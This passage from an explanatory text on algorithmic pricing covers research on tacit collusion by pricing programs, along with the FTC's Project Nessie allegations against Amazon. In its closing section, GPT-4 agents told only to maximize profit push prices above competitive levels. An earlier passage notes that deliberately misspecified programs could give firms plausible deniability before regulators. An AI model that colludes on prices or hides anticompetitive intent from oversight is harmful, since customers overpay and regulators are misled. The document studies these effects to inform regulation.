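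Curves of this kind may fail if several batteries run on the same software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* documents synchronised bidding in the Australian market. An update to shared software could change many bids at once, and a curve fitted while rivals kept the same bidding strategies would not predict the result.

Other people's new batteries also change the curve. In Australia, battery capacity tripled in a year, but RenewEconomy reports that the batteries' revenue in the December quarter rose only $1 million. The gap between their buying and selling prices had shrunk 57 per cent, from $243 per megawatt-hour to about $104. In the example, a second identical battery would narrow the gap from $50 to $33 and cut the first one's profit by more than half, even if both owners bid as well as possible.

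For daily bidding, a battery owner can refit the curve as prices change. Someone deciding whether to build a battery can't rely on refitting, because the money is spent before the new prices appear. The return depends on how many other investors looking at the same price gap also decide to build.

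## Competing sellers who each fit a monopolist's demand curve

The Texas generators that reused a three-day-old curve knew how much their rivals had offered at each price, but many online sellers set prices without taking competitors into account. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) cites a study of best-selling products on Amazon, which estimated that only 2.4 per cent of sellers ran pricing programs that used competitors' prices. A program without this information can still record its own prices and sales, fit a demand curve to them and charge the price that looks best, as a monopolist would.

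A monopolist's demand curve is misspecified for a seller with rivals, because its sales also depend on what the rivals charge. When competing sellers all fit such a curve, their prices can settle well above the competitive level, so customers pay more. Economists disagree about how robust this result is, mainly because they make different assumptions about how long sellers keep experimenting with their prices.

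In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) call a seller oblivious if its demand model includes only its own price, and informed if the model also includes its rivals' prices.

### Two sellers and two prices

Sellers A and B have no costs. With prices in dollars, each of them sells

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

thousand units a day. If B charges *b*, A earns the most by charging 1.25 + 0.2*b*. The two prices are best responses to each other when both equal 2.5/1.6, or $1.56. At this Nash equilibrium, each seller earns $2,441 a day.

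If the sellers instead chose one price *p* together, each would sell 2.5 − 0.6*p*. Their revenue would be highest at 2.5/1.2, or $2.08, where each would earn $2,604 a day. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, customers would pay a third more and buy 20 per cent less, while the sellers would earn 7 per cent more. Sellers who know the formula would find this joint-profit price hard to sustain, because if B charges $2.08, A can earn $2,778 by cutting its price to $1.67.

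### The slope an oblivious seller finds

Suppose both sellers charge about $1.50, and A tests its demand by charging $1.40 on some days and $1.60 on others. If B stays at $1.50, A sells 1,700 units on the cheap days and 1,500 on the expensive ones. A therefore estimates a slope of −1, which is the true effect of its own price. It would find the same slope, on average, if B's price also varied but independently of A's. The fitted line is 3.1 − *p*, where the 3.1 includes the effect of B's average price, and the best price on this line is $1.55. This is A's best response to B's average price, so A chooses the right price without knowing that B exists.

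Now suppose B happens to charge $1.40 and $1.60 on the same days as A. A sells 1,660 units on the cheap days and 1,540 on the expensive ones, because B's higher price keeps some of A's customers from switching. A's fitted line is 2.5 − 0.6*p*, and the best price on that line is $2.08. B fits the same line, so both sellers move to the price that maximizes their joint profit. Each then sells 1,250 units, exactly as its line predicts, so neither has reason to suspect a mistake.

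This is a case of omitted-variable bias. A's regression leaves out B's price, so it attributes the effect of that price to A's own. In general, if B's price tends to be *r* dollars higher on days when A's is one dollar higher, A finds a slope of −1 + 0.4*r*. (Hansen and colleagues write that sellers "overestimate" their price sensitivity in such cases, but a slope of −0.6 in place of −1 is an underestimate.)

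### Conjectural variations

A seller may act as if raising its own price will change a rival's price. Economists call the size of that change, per unit increase in the seller's own price, a conjecture or conjectural variation. The idea goes back to a 1924 textbook by Arthur Bowley.

Suppose A's conjecture is *r* and it considers a small price rise. For each cent, it gains a cent on every unit it sells. It expects to lose sales at a rate of 1 − 0.4*r*, because it believes B will follow part of the way. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel, so A's sales equal *p*(1 − 0.4*r*). If both sellers have the same conjecture and charge the same price, sales are also 2.5 − 0.6*p*, which gives

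*p* = 2.5 / (2 − 0.4(1 + *r*)).

| Conjecture *r* | Slope A acts on | Price | Daily revenue of each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.2 | $1.39 | $2,315 |
| 0 | −1 | $1.56 | $2,441 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | $1.79 | $2,551 |
| 1 | −0.6 | $2.08 | $2,604 |

A seller with a conjecture of zero treats its rival's price as fixed, which leads to the Nash equilibrium. With a conjecture of one, it expects its rival to match every price change, which leads to the price that maximizes joint profit.

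*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) describes the usual objection that a seller's conjecture need not match how its rivals react. In 1981 Timothy Bresnahan proposed allowing only conjectures that do match. That restriction would put *r* at about 0.21 and the price at $1.65 in this duopoly, so a seller who expected its rival to match every price rise would be badly wrong.

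An oblivious seller finds the same slopes as those in the table when its rival's price moves with its own. So a biased regression leads to the same price as a false belief about a rival's reactions, even though an oblivious seller has no beliefs about rivals. It therefore matters whether and why competitors' prices move together in the data.

### Many possible resting points

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, studied two sellers who repeatedly fit a monopolist's demand curve to their own past prices and sales. Pricing specialists had suggested that such curves might account for competition because the data come from a competitive market. Cooper and colleagues found that whether they do depends on what the sellers know and where they start. In some cases prices reach the Nash equilibrium, and in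 others they reach the price that maximizes joint profit. In still others, prices can settle at many possible points, between these two or elsewhere, some of which leave the sellers better off than the Nash equilibrium.

A three-day history is enough to fix the price at one of these points. Suppose demand has no random noise and the sellers have charged:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
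| Seller A | $1.89 | $1.69 | $1.79 |
| Seller B | $1.89 | $1.79 | $1.69 |

In each seller's data, the rival's price moves half as much as the seller's own. Each seller fits a slope of −0.8 and calculates a best price of $1.79, which is also its average price so far. On day 4 both charge $1.79. That observation lies exactly on both fitted lines and leaves them unchanged, so both keep charging $1.79 from then on. With other price histories, two sellers who charge the same price can settle anywhere between $1.25 and $2.08.

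This result establishes which prices can last, but someone chose the three-day history that the sellers start with, and there is no reason given to expect real sellers to start with one that leads to high prices rather than low ones. The sellers also never experiment, and demand has none of the noise that would normally disturb such a balance.

### When experiments are precise

Hansen and colleagues gave the sellers a bandit algorithm, which does experiment. It treats each possible price as a slot machine, or one-armed bandit, with an unknown average payout, and has to find the best one while playing. Their version, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each price a score equal to its average profit so far plus a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried. It always charges the price with the highest score.

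In their simulations, two sellers could charge any of 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00. The Nash price was $0.40, and the price that maximised joint profit was $0.80. The prices after two million rounds depended on how much random noise affected each round's profit. In the noisiest setting, the noise was up to 10 in either direction, far larger than a typical profit of about 0.14, and the median price was $0.47. When the noise was at most 0.1, the median price was $0.75. The share of simulations in which the two sellers' prices ended up within a cent of each other rose from 3 to 69 per cent.

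Hansen and colleagues could prove why this happens only for a simple case with two prices, no noise and two sellers who both use UCB. Suppose A and B can charge only $1.56 or $2.08. Each earns $2,441 a day if both charge the low price and $2,604 if both charge the high one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns $2,767 and the other $2,170. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

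In the first two days, UCB tries each price once. If both sellers try them in the same order, each records $2,604 for the high price and $2,441 for the low one. If they try them in opposite orders, each records $2,170 for the high price and $2,767 for the low one. Either way, the two programs now have identical records and follow the same rule, so they charge the same price as each other from day 3 on. The high price then always brings in $2,604 and the low one $2,441, and the share of days at the low price shrinks towards zero.

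Noise breaks this lockstep because it gives the two programs different records, and deliberate randomness also breaks it. Hansen and colleagues also tested a simpler algorithm that charges a random price one per cent of the time and otherwise the price with the highest average profit. The median price with this algorithm was $0.41 or $0.42 at every level of noise.

Hansen and colleagues then looked for signs of the same effect in Amazon price records for 830 products, comparing the two most prominent sellers of each. The correlation between the two sellers' prices tended to be close to either zero or one. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the simulations, but the researchers didn't know the sellers' algorithms or costs and don't claim to have ruled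 out other explanations.

### One round of experiments

Two identical programs in near-perfect lockstep are a special case. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) makes much weaker assumptions. Each firm starts with a period of random prices, drawn independently of the other firms' prices, which might represent the years before it bought pricing software. It then stops experimenting, and in every later period it fits a line to its own prices and sales and charges the price that looks best according to that line.

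The sellers' estimated slopes are unbiased at first, because their prices vary independently. Suppose A and B have both varied their prices slightly around $1.30. Each finds a slope of −1 and moves to its best response, $1.51. Both have now raised their prices by 21 cents at the same time. This shared movement in their records makes their next estimated slopes less steep, so they raise their prices again, and each further rise adds to the correlation between their prices. If the initial experiments were small enough and the process runs for long enough, both sellers end up at the joint-profit price of $2.08.

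If they start at $1.80 instead, they first cut their prices together to $1.61. The shared cut also makes the estimated slopes less steep, and prices climb back towards $1.80. Once a price equals its own past average, it stops adding variation to the record, so it stays there. Baek and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small experiments and a long horizon, firms that start at a common price between the Nash and joint-profit prices also end at that price. From any other starting point, prices go to the joint-profit level, or to the highest price the firms allow if that is lower.

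Firms that start at different prices can also end up above the Nash equilibrium. This happens whenever all of them start above their best responses to the others' average price, or all start below. Starting prices of $1.70 and $1.80 meet this condition, since the best responses are $1.61 and $1.59. Prices of $1.40 and $1.80 don't, because A would raise its price and B would cut it. If two sellers with this demand formula draw their average starting prices at random from any range that includes the Nash price, they have at least a 40 per cent chance of meeting the condition. Baek and colleagues also show that in a duopoly, prices that don't meet the condition at the start still converge to a point that meets it or lies on its boundary. If the firms later experiment again around prices that meet the condition, the second round ends above the Nash equilibrium.

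For a more realistic test, Baek and colleagues simulated the market for flats in central Boston, using published estimates of how renters respond to price, size and other features. The simulation contained 801 representative flats, each with its own pricing program, and 920 representative households. They set each landlord's costs so that the observed rents were the Nash equilibrium. If the landlords had maximized their joint profit, a typical rent would have been about 25 per cent higher.

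Each program varied its rent at random around a starting level for 50 periods, then fitted and refitted its curve for 450 more. The average starting level ranged from 20 per cent below the observed rents to 30 per cent above. For most starting levels, the median rent ended above the Nash level. The tenth-percentile rent usually did too, except when rents had started close to the Nash level. In a separate test with starting levels 20 per cent above and below the observed rents, most rents were already above the Nash level after five periods of refitting, and rents changed little after about fifty.

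The simulation shows that the effect doesn't depend on having only two sellers or a straight demand line. It can't show that Boston's real rents are too high, since it assumes that the observed rents are competitive. It also treats every flat as a separate firm.

Larger initial experiments weaken the effect because they give each firm more price variation of its own. Chance also matters when the experiments are short. Baek and colleagues simulated a duopoly with a Nash price of 0.67 and a joint-profit price of 1. Both firms started at 0.66 and experimented for 100 periods. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the Nash price, and the rest ended up close to 1.

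### Experiments that happen at the same time

Light and Wang study sellers who never stop experimenting. Each seller varies its price around a central level and fits a line to the latest batch of data. It then moves its central price part of the way towards the best price according to that line, and starts again with smaller variations. They prove that under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to those of a conjectural variations equilibrium. If no seller sees any rival's price, the conjecture is the *r* in the sellers' data, the amount by which a rival's test price tends to rise when a seller's own test price rises by one.

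Suppose A and B each switch between a normal price and a slightly higher test price. If B charges its test price on 75 per cent of the days when A does, and on 25 per cent of the other days, *r* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Prices converge to $1.79, as if each seller expected the other to match half of any price change. If the tests always coincide, *r* is 1 and prices converge to $2.08. If the tests are independent, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium.

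Light and Wang give several reasons why independent companies' experiments might coincide. Amazon limits how often outside software can request data or change prices, which encourages batching changes at regular times. Many sellers use the same few repricing services, and some of these reset prices at night, when sales are low. Sales events such as Black Friday also move many prices at once. None of this requires an agreement between sellers, and a seller might not know that its experiments coincide with others'.

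A's and B's prices are correlated in these data, but A's price changes don't cause B's. If A raised its price permanently, B's test schedule would stay the same. The regression can't show whether B reacts to A's prices or happens to run its tests at the same time.

Seeing some rivals' prices doesn't always bring the market closer to the Nash equilibrium. In one of Light and Wang's examples, several small sellers watch a large seller but not one another. All the sellers' experiments are positively correlated, but after a small seller accounts for the large seller's price, the other small sellers' remaining price movements go in the opposite direction from its own. The conjecture becomes negative, and prices can end up below the Nash level. If every seller sees every rival's price, the bias disappears and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium, even when the experiments are correlated. The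 experiments can't coincide exactly, because a regression can't separate the effects of two prices that always move together.

### Sellers who keep experimenting

Wu and Zeevi make the strongest case against the idea that ignoring rivals keeps prices high. In every period, each of their sellers refits its demand curve to all its past data and charges the price that looks best plus a random amount. These amounts are independent across sellers, and the outcome depends on how quickly they shrink.

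If sellers experiment too little, random noise in demand permanently distorts their estimates, as it can for a lone seller. If they experiment more but gradually reduce it, the noise averages out, but the average price still settles at a different level in each run. In simulations of this section's duopoly over 80,000 periods, most runs ended above the Nash price when the sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate. When one seller kept its experiments larger for longer, prices clustered tightly around the Nash level, and no runs ended near the joint-profit price. High prices seem to require sellers to experiment in similar ways, which real competitors would rarely do without coordinating.

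A seller also has a reason to vary its price more than its rival does. Suppose the correlation between A's and B's past prices is 0.5. If both have varied their prices equally, *r* is 0.5 for each, and both charge $1.79 and earn $2,551 a day. If A's price has varied twice as much as B's, B's price moves by only 25 cents for each dollar change in A's, while A's moves by a dollar for each dollar change in B's. A then estimates a demand slope of −0.9, which is nearly right, and B estimates −0.6. A's price settles at $1.74 and B's at $2.00. A earns $2,713 a day before the cost of its experiments, and B earns $2,392, less than it would at the Nash equilibrium.

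B can protect itself by experimenting more, and then A has a reason to do the same. Wu and Zeevi call this a "spiral-up". It ends when both sellers keep varying their prices by a constant amount. They prove that prices then converge to the Nash equilibrium, apart from the random variation, as long as the experiments are strong enough relative to the bias. This condition seems to require far more experimentation than is necessary in practice, because prices also converged in all 18 simulated settings that Wu and Zeevi used to test it, even though all 18 violated it by a wide margin.

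The random price changes permanently reduce what the sellers earn, because any price above or below the best one earns less. The average loss in the duopoly equals the variance of the random amount. If each seller moves its price by up to 20 cents in either direction, with every amount equally likely, the loss is about $13 a day, or 0.5% of revenue.

### Why the two results differ

Baek and colleagues find high prices and Wu and Zeevi find competitive ones, although the sellers in both papers experiment independently and fit the same kind of line to the same kind of data. The results differ because Baek and colleagues' sellers stop experimenting. After that, the only new variation in a seller's record comes from its own refitting, and the sellers refit in the same direction. In Wu and Zeevi's paper, every period adds independent variation, which eventually outweighs any shared movement from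 the past.

By a rough calculation, this might take years if sellers change their prices daily. Suppose A and B have both charged $1.60 for 50 days and then $2.00 for another 50. The squared deviations from each seller's average price of $1.80 add up to 4, and all of this variation is shared, so *r* is 1. Random changes of up to 20 cents then add about 0.013 a day to each seller's own variation. It takes 300 days for this independent variation to reach 4 and bring *r* down to 0.5, and 2,700 days, more than seven years, to bring it down to 0.1. A program that changes prices every hour would make 2,700 changes in about 16 weeks. Discarding old data, as Light and Wang's sellers do, would shorten the time further. But customers could still pay too much for a long time before the market becomes competitive.

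Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the market. Executives who rarely experiment, like those in the consultants' report that Keskin and Zeevi cite, resemble the firms in Baek and colleagues' model after the initial phase. Large online platforms run price experiments constantly, which is closer to Wu and Zeevi's model, but Light and Wang give good reasons to doubt that the experiments are independent. Wu and Zeevi describe high prices among oblivious sellers as failures to learn rather than collusion. They may be right about the cause, but customers pay the same price in either case.

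### The advantage of being informed

An informed seller includes its rival's price in the regression, so it finds the true slope of −1 even if the two prices have tended to move together. It doesn't need large permanent experiments to protect itself and can let them shrink over time. Wu and Zeevi prove that if both sellers are informed, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium and the cost of experimenting fades away. If only one is informed, prices still converge, but only the oblivious seller goes on paying for its experiments. With random changes of up to 20 cents, A's long-run revenue in the duopoly is:

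| | B is oblivious | B is informed |
|---|---|---|
| A is oblivious | $2,428 | $2,428 |
| A is informed | $2,441 | $2,441 |

Being informed is therefore the dominant choice for both A and B, meaning that it is better for each whatever the other does. Wu and Zeevi show that this also holds with more than two sellers. They conclude that sellers shouldn't count on ignorance to bring higher prices.

The figure in the top left cell assumes that the spiral has ended. Two oblivious sellers who both stopped experimenting early might earn as much as $2,604 each, more than any figure in the table. Wu and Zeevi argue that a seller would give in to the temptation to experiment more, but they don't model how much a seller chooses to experiment and leave that to future work.

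The ranking can also change if the sellers' experiments are correlated. Light and Wang report that even in simple markets with two sellers, observing a rival can either raise or lower a seller's revenue. The duopoly shows how, if one ignores the cost of experiments. Suppose first that the experiments nearly always coincide, so that *r* is close to 1. If B is oblivious, A earns about $2,604 by being oblivious too and about $2,705 by being informed. If B is informed, A earns about $2,337 or $2,441. Being informed is better by about 4 per cent in both cases. (If both sellers take this advice they end up at $2,441 each, worse off than when neither knew anything, and their customers are better off.)

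If the experiments are instead only weakly correlated, with *r* at 0.2, A earns more by being oblivious than by being informed, but only by 0.2 per cent. It earns $2,489 rather than $2,484 if B is oblivious, and $2,446 rather than $2,441 if B is informed. A's small error leads it to charge slightly more than its best response. This increases demand for B's product, so B raises its own price too, but by less. The coffee shop made the same small gain by anticipating its rival's reaction, whereas A makes it by accident. A seller would find this hard to exploit on purpose, because it would have to know the demand formula and how its rival experiments.

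### Knowing prices but not reasons

In Wu and Zeevi's model, an informed seller has a record of its rivals' prices but no information about their costs, aims or methods. To set tomorrow's price, it assumes each rival will charge its own past average. If B's average has been $1.70, A charges $1.25 + 0.2 × $1.70 = $1.59. This is the second of the four levels of knowledge.

Better forecasts of B's prices would earn A almost nothing extra in this market. Suppose B is oblivious and keeps varying its price by up to 20 cents around the Nash price. If A knew each of B's prices in advance and responded perfectly, it would earn about 50 cents a day more than by relying on B's average price, on revenue of $2,441. Predicting B's prices with a model of its reasoning could not gain A more than this.

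Like the copper planner, oblivious programs can harm a market without modelling anyone in it. Two that settle at $2.08 charge a third more than the competitive price without communicating. A regulator who inspected either program would find an ordinary demand curve and no sign of collusion. Hansen and colleagues raise the possibility that firms could choose to be "willfully misspecified" for this reason. Wu and Zeevi add that such programs offer plausible deniability, since there is little agreement about which learning methods the law should regard as correct.

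The results also suggest that a rule requiring this kind of ignorance would be hard to maintain. In Wu and Zeevi's model, every oblivious seller can earn more by starting to look at its rivals' prices. If experiments nearly always coincide, the gain in the duopoly is about 4 per cent of revenue, which is a strong incentive in a business with thin margins. However, the gain comes only from knowing prices. A rule that banned detailed models of rivals' minds but allowed records of their prices would cost an informed seller nothing in this model, and would preserve the information that brings prices down to the competitive level.

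Some sellers can't collect all the rival prices they would need. Light and Wang point out that a shop on Amazon also competes with other websites and with local stores. Such a seller can still remove most of the bias by timing its price tests at random, independently of any shared schedule, because its rivals' prices will then be about the same on average whether its own price is high or low.

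## Pricing programs that react to rivals' prices

The informed sellers in Wu and Zeevi's model see their rivals' prices but don't try to predict how those prices will respond to their own. Many online shops now use software that responds automatically when a competitor changes a price, and other sellers can learn to predict these responses. A shop that knows its rivals will match a price rise can charge more without losing many customers, and to predict this it needs to know how often they match but not necessarily why.

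### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is suing Amazon over several pricing practices, including a program code-named Project Nessie. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether other shops' pricing software followed Amazon's prices, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price." It then built Nessie, which predicted how likely the shop with the lowest price for a product was to match an increase. Amazon raised its prices where a match was most likely, and kept them up after the other shop matched them.

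The other shops often took a while to respond, and until they did, Amazon was more expensive. The FTC alleges that Amazon considered this risk worth taking if others followed at least 20 per cent of the time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Amazon buys a product for $8 and sells 120 a day at $10, for a profit of $240. If it raises the price to $11 and its rival follows, Amazon sells 108 and earns $324. If the rival doesn't follow, Amazon sells 73 and earns $219. The possible gain of $84 is four times the possible loss of $21, so the increase raises average profit if the rival follows more than one time in five. Even when the rival follows, Amazon's revenue falls slightly, from $1,200 to $1,188. The FTC alleges that Nessie likewise reduced Amazon's sales revenue in 2015 but added $363 million to its profit.

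The complaint cites Amazon's estimates that Nessie added $334 million to profit in 2018 and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. These figures exclude whatever shoppers overpaid at other shops that followed Amazon's price increases.

Amazon could have made such predictions without modelling anyone's reasoning. It could have recorded its past price rises, noted which ones each shop matched, and estimated the chance of a match from facts such as the product type and the size of the rise. The result would be a fitted reaction curve, like the one coffee shop A fitted to B's prices. Such a curve works well when the rival's price also comes from a program with a fixed matching rule, because there is little reasoning to model. The curve would fail if the other shops noticed the pattern and changed their rules. The alleged profit was almost as high in 2018 as in 2015, which suggests that most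 of them didn't.

Some of Amazon's alleged decisions depended on predicting how people would react. The FTC says Amazon switched Nessie off during the holiday season and its Prime Day sale, when the media paid more attention to its prices, and ran it more widely afterwards. But the complaint attributes these decisions to the company, not to the algorithm.

Amazon disputes this account. Its spokesperson Doyle told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" an old algorithm. Courthouse News quotes Doyle as saying that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. According to Doyle, Amazon ran it on a subset of products for a few years, then scrapped it because it didn't work as intended. The FTC alleges that Amazon was already selling these products at a profit, and that it paused Nessie in 2019 because of regulatory scrutiny. The FTC also alleges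 that in January 2022 a senior executive asked about turning "our old friend Nessie" back on. Amazon's records of costs and prices should help the court decide between the two accounts.

Amazon also argued that matching prices is lawful unless the companies agree to do it. In September 2024 Judge John Chun allowed the Nessie claim to proceed. In his *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024), he accepted that parallel pricing alone is not illegal, but held that it can be unfair if a company has an anticompetitive purpose. He found that the FTC had sufficiently alleged such a purpose by claiming that Amazon aimed its price rises at products whose sellers were matching it. Amazon's knowledge of its rivals' reactions is therefore central to the case.

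Chun will hear the case without a jury in a trial scheduled to begin on 29 March 2027. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that both sides answered each other's pretrial motions on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. The trial date may still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone it.

### A rival that responds within the hour

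Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise simply because one seller changes its prices faster than another. They collected hourly prices from the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The fast retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more.

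The two coffee shops show how speed can have this effect. If they set prices at the same time, each charges $4 and earns $32. Now suppose A changes its price only on Sundays, while B's software sets its best response within the hour. A then does best to charge $4.29, the same price it chose after fitting B's reaction, and B responds with $4.07. A's revenue rises slightly, and B's rises to $33.15. Customers pay more at both shops, and the faster shop is cheaper, as in the data.

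The price rise is larger when the products are closer substitutes. If each shop gained 1.6 crates instead of one for every dollar its rival charged, the Nash price would be $5. With a fast B, A would charge $6.18 and B $5.47.

B's software matters because it commits B to a reaction. A is willing to raise its price on Sunday because it knows that B will follow that day. Economists long doubted that a firm could make such a commitment credible, but Brown and MacKay argue that a firm can do so by investing in fast, automated pricing.

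Neither shop has to model the other's reasoning. B needs only A's current price and its own demand formula. A can use B's reaction line but doesn't need it. If A varies its price from week to week and fits a demand curve that leaves out B's price, its sales data already include the effect of B's response, so A finds the right price, $4.29, without knowing that B exists. A's estimate is correct because its price changes cause B's. Two sellers that ignore each other's prices would each misjudge demand if those prices just happened to move together.

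B could earn more if its program matched A's price. As with the earlier price-matching promise, both shops would then charge $6, and each would earn $36. B would then have an incentive to undercut A, but its program would not. Brown and MacKay show that when all firms use such programs, simple linear rules can sustain even the price that maximizes joint profit, without the punishments that cartels use.

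According to JD Supra's *Judge Cuts Unrevealed Slice of FTC's Amazon Case, But a Lot Remains*, Amazon complained that the FTC attacks it both for matching rivals' lowest prices too often and, in the Nessie claim, for not matching them often enough. But both practices can raise prices. A shop that always matches gives its rivals little reason to cut their prices, and a shop that knows its rivals will match an increase has a reason to raise its own.

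Reaction rules can also fail badly. Brown and MacKay mention two sellers of the same book on Amazon whose pricing rules did not account for whether anyone would buy it. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the price eventually reached nearly $24 million. At that rate, a price starting at $100 would take about 52 rounds to reach $24 million.

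The allergy data can't show how much of the price gap is due to speed, since the slower retailers' customers may also be less sensitive to price. Brown and MacKay therefore calibrated a model to the retailers' prices and market shares. It predicts that the pricing technology raises average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, compared with a market where all five retailers set prices simultaneously. They also cite a study of petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found higher prices in two-station markets only when both stations had adopted better pricing technology. This fits poorly with the coffee example, where one fast shop is enough to raise prices. Both stations may have committed to reaction rules, or their programs may have learned to collude.

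### How a table of profits starts a price war

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether pricing programs can learn to collude. Much of the later research built on this paper. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and learned from their profits using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program had a table with a row for every combination of the two prices in the last round and a column for every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

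Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry in the current row, but sometimes tries a random one. After each round it updates the entry it used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, slightly below 1, is the weight it gives to the next round.

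The programs typically gained 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over the Nash equilibrium. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. The response matters because many economists count high prices as collusion only if sellers sustain them by punishing price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, quotes Calvano and colleagues taking this view.

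A much smaller table shows how this can happen. Suppose the coffee shops' programs can charge only $3.50 or $6, and each gives the next round's profit a weight of 0.95. If both charge $6, each earns $36. If only one charges $3.50, it earns $38.50 and the other earns $21. If both charge $3.50, each earns $29.75. Suppose both programs have learned these entries:

| Prices in the last round | Entry for $3.50 | Entry for $6 |
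|---|---|---|
| The same | 716.6 | 720.0 |
| Different | 713.8 | 699.1 |

As long as the two prices are the same, $6 has the higher entry, so both programs keep charging it. If someone forces A to charge $3.50 for one round, the prices differ, so both programs use the second row in the next round and charge $3.50. The prices then match, and both programs return to $6. The cut earned A an extra $2.50 in the first round but cost it $6.25 in the second, which is why the entry for cutting the price, 716.6, is below the entry for leaving it at $6.

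B's table contains no information about A's costs or aims, or even that the other price belongs to a seller, though an observer might say that B punished A and then forgave it. The entries reflect the profits that followed each price in the past, which depended on how A reacted. The table therefore combines a fitted reaction with the value of future profits.

The entries reflect one rival's reactions, so they may be wrong for another. Against a shop that always charges $3.50, this program would alternate between $6 and $3.50 until it had learned new entries. During that time it would earn an average of $25.38, 15 per cent less than it could. A seller that modelled its rivals might detect much sooner that the shop never responds to price changes.

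Critics of these experiments point out that learning is very slow, typically taking hundreds of thousands of rounds in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. One reply is that companies can train their programs in a simulation before using them. This works only if the simulated rival reacts much like the real one. Otherwise, the entries the program has learned may be wrong from the start.

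The outcome also depends on the settings. In the coffee example, a pair of tables that always lead to $3.50 is just as stable as the pair above, because neither program would gain by raising its price alone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss two works on a different class of learning programs, which reached high prices only when their ability to explore was limited. These results suggest that high prices without punishment come from poor learning, and that better software would lower prices.

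### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this is not always true. They study two sellers, one of which starts using a pricing program before the other chooses its own. The first seller's program guarantees "no regret", which means that its regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret as the extra profit per round that the best single price would have earned in hindsight.

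They prove that prices end up well above the competitive level if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. This holds even if the second seller never reacts to the first seller's prices, and so can't threaten the first seller.

For example, suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 and always chooses the cheaper seller, and neither seller has any costs. Ordinary competition would drive the price close to zero. Instead, the second seller draws its price at random in every round. It charges $100 half of the time, and $65 or $49 a quarter of the time each. The first seller's program learns how well each price does against this lottery:

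| First seller's price | Share of rounds in which it sells | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Just under $49 | 100% | $49.00 |
| Just under $65 | 75% | $48.75 |
| Just under $100 | 50% | $50.00 |

It settles just under $100. The second seller makes the sale in the other half of the rounds and earns $28.50 per round on average. The buyer pays an average of $78.50.

The second seller could earn nearly $100 a round by always charging slightly less than the first, but only until the first seller's program learned to undercut it and prices fell. The lottery works because the other program adapts to it.

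To design this lottery, the second seller needs to know only that its rival will eventually find the best fixed price. This is a very simple model of another agent. The seller could also find a profitable lottery by trial and error, treating the other program as part of the market.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can prove only low price levels, but their numerical tests suggest prices of at least 74 per cent of the monopoly price. Their model has only two sellers and a fixed total demand, and the first seller never replaces its program. When both sellers use common no-regret methods in the simplest version of the market, where the cheaper seller gets every sale, prices become competitive. So the result depends on one seller learning while the other takes advantage of how it learns.

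Hartline describes a stricter standard called no swap regret. A seller meets it if it could not have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. An opponent can earn more against an ordinary no-regret program than against a rational rival that knew the opponent's strategy, and the stricter standard prevents this. Average prices become competitive if both sellers meet the standard. It is not enough for one seller to meet it, because the other can still use a lottery.

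Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed using swap regret to detect collusion. In the example, this test would flag the second seller. Given the prices the first seller actually charged, the second could have earned nearly $100 a round instead of $28.50 by charging $99.98. A regulator that knew both sellers' prices, costs and demand could calculate this without knowing how either program set its prices.

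### Language models that set prices

Language models also weaken the objection that programs learn too slowly to collude in practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first released in 2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each round, an agent received past prices, sales and profits, along with notes it had written in earlier rounds. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices rose above the Nash level within 300 rounds, whereas Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands. A Q-learning program has to learn everything from its own sales, without the knowledge of prices and competition that a language model gets from its training text.

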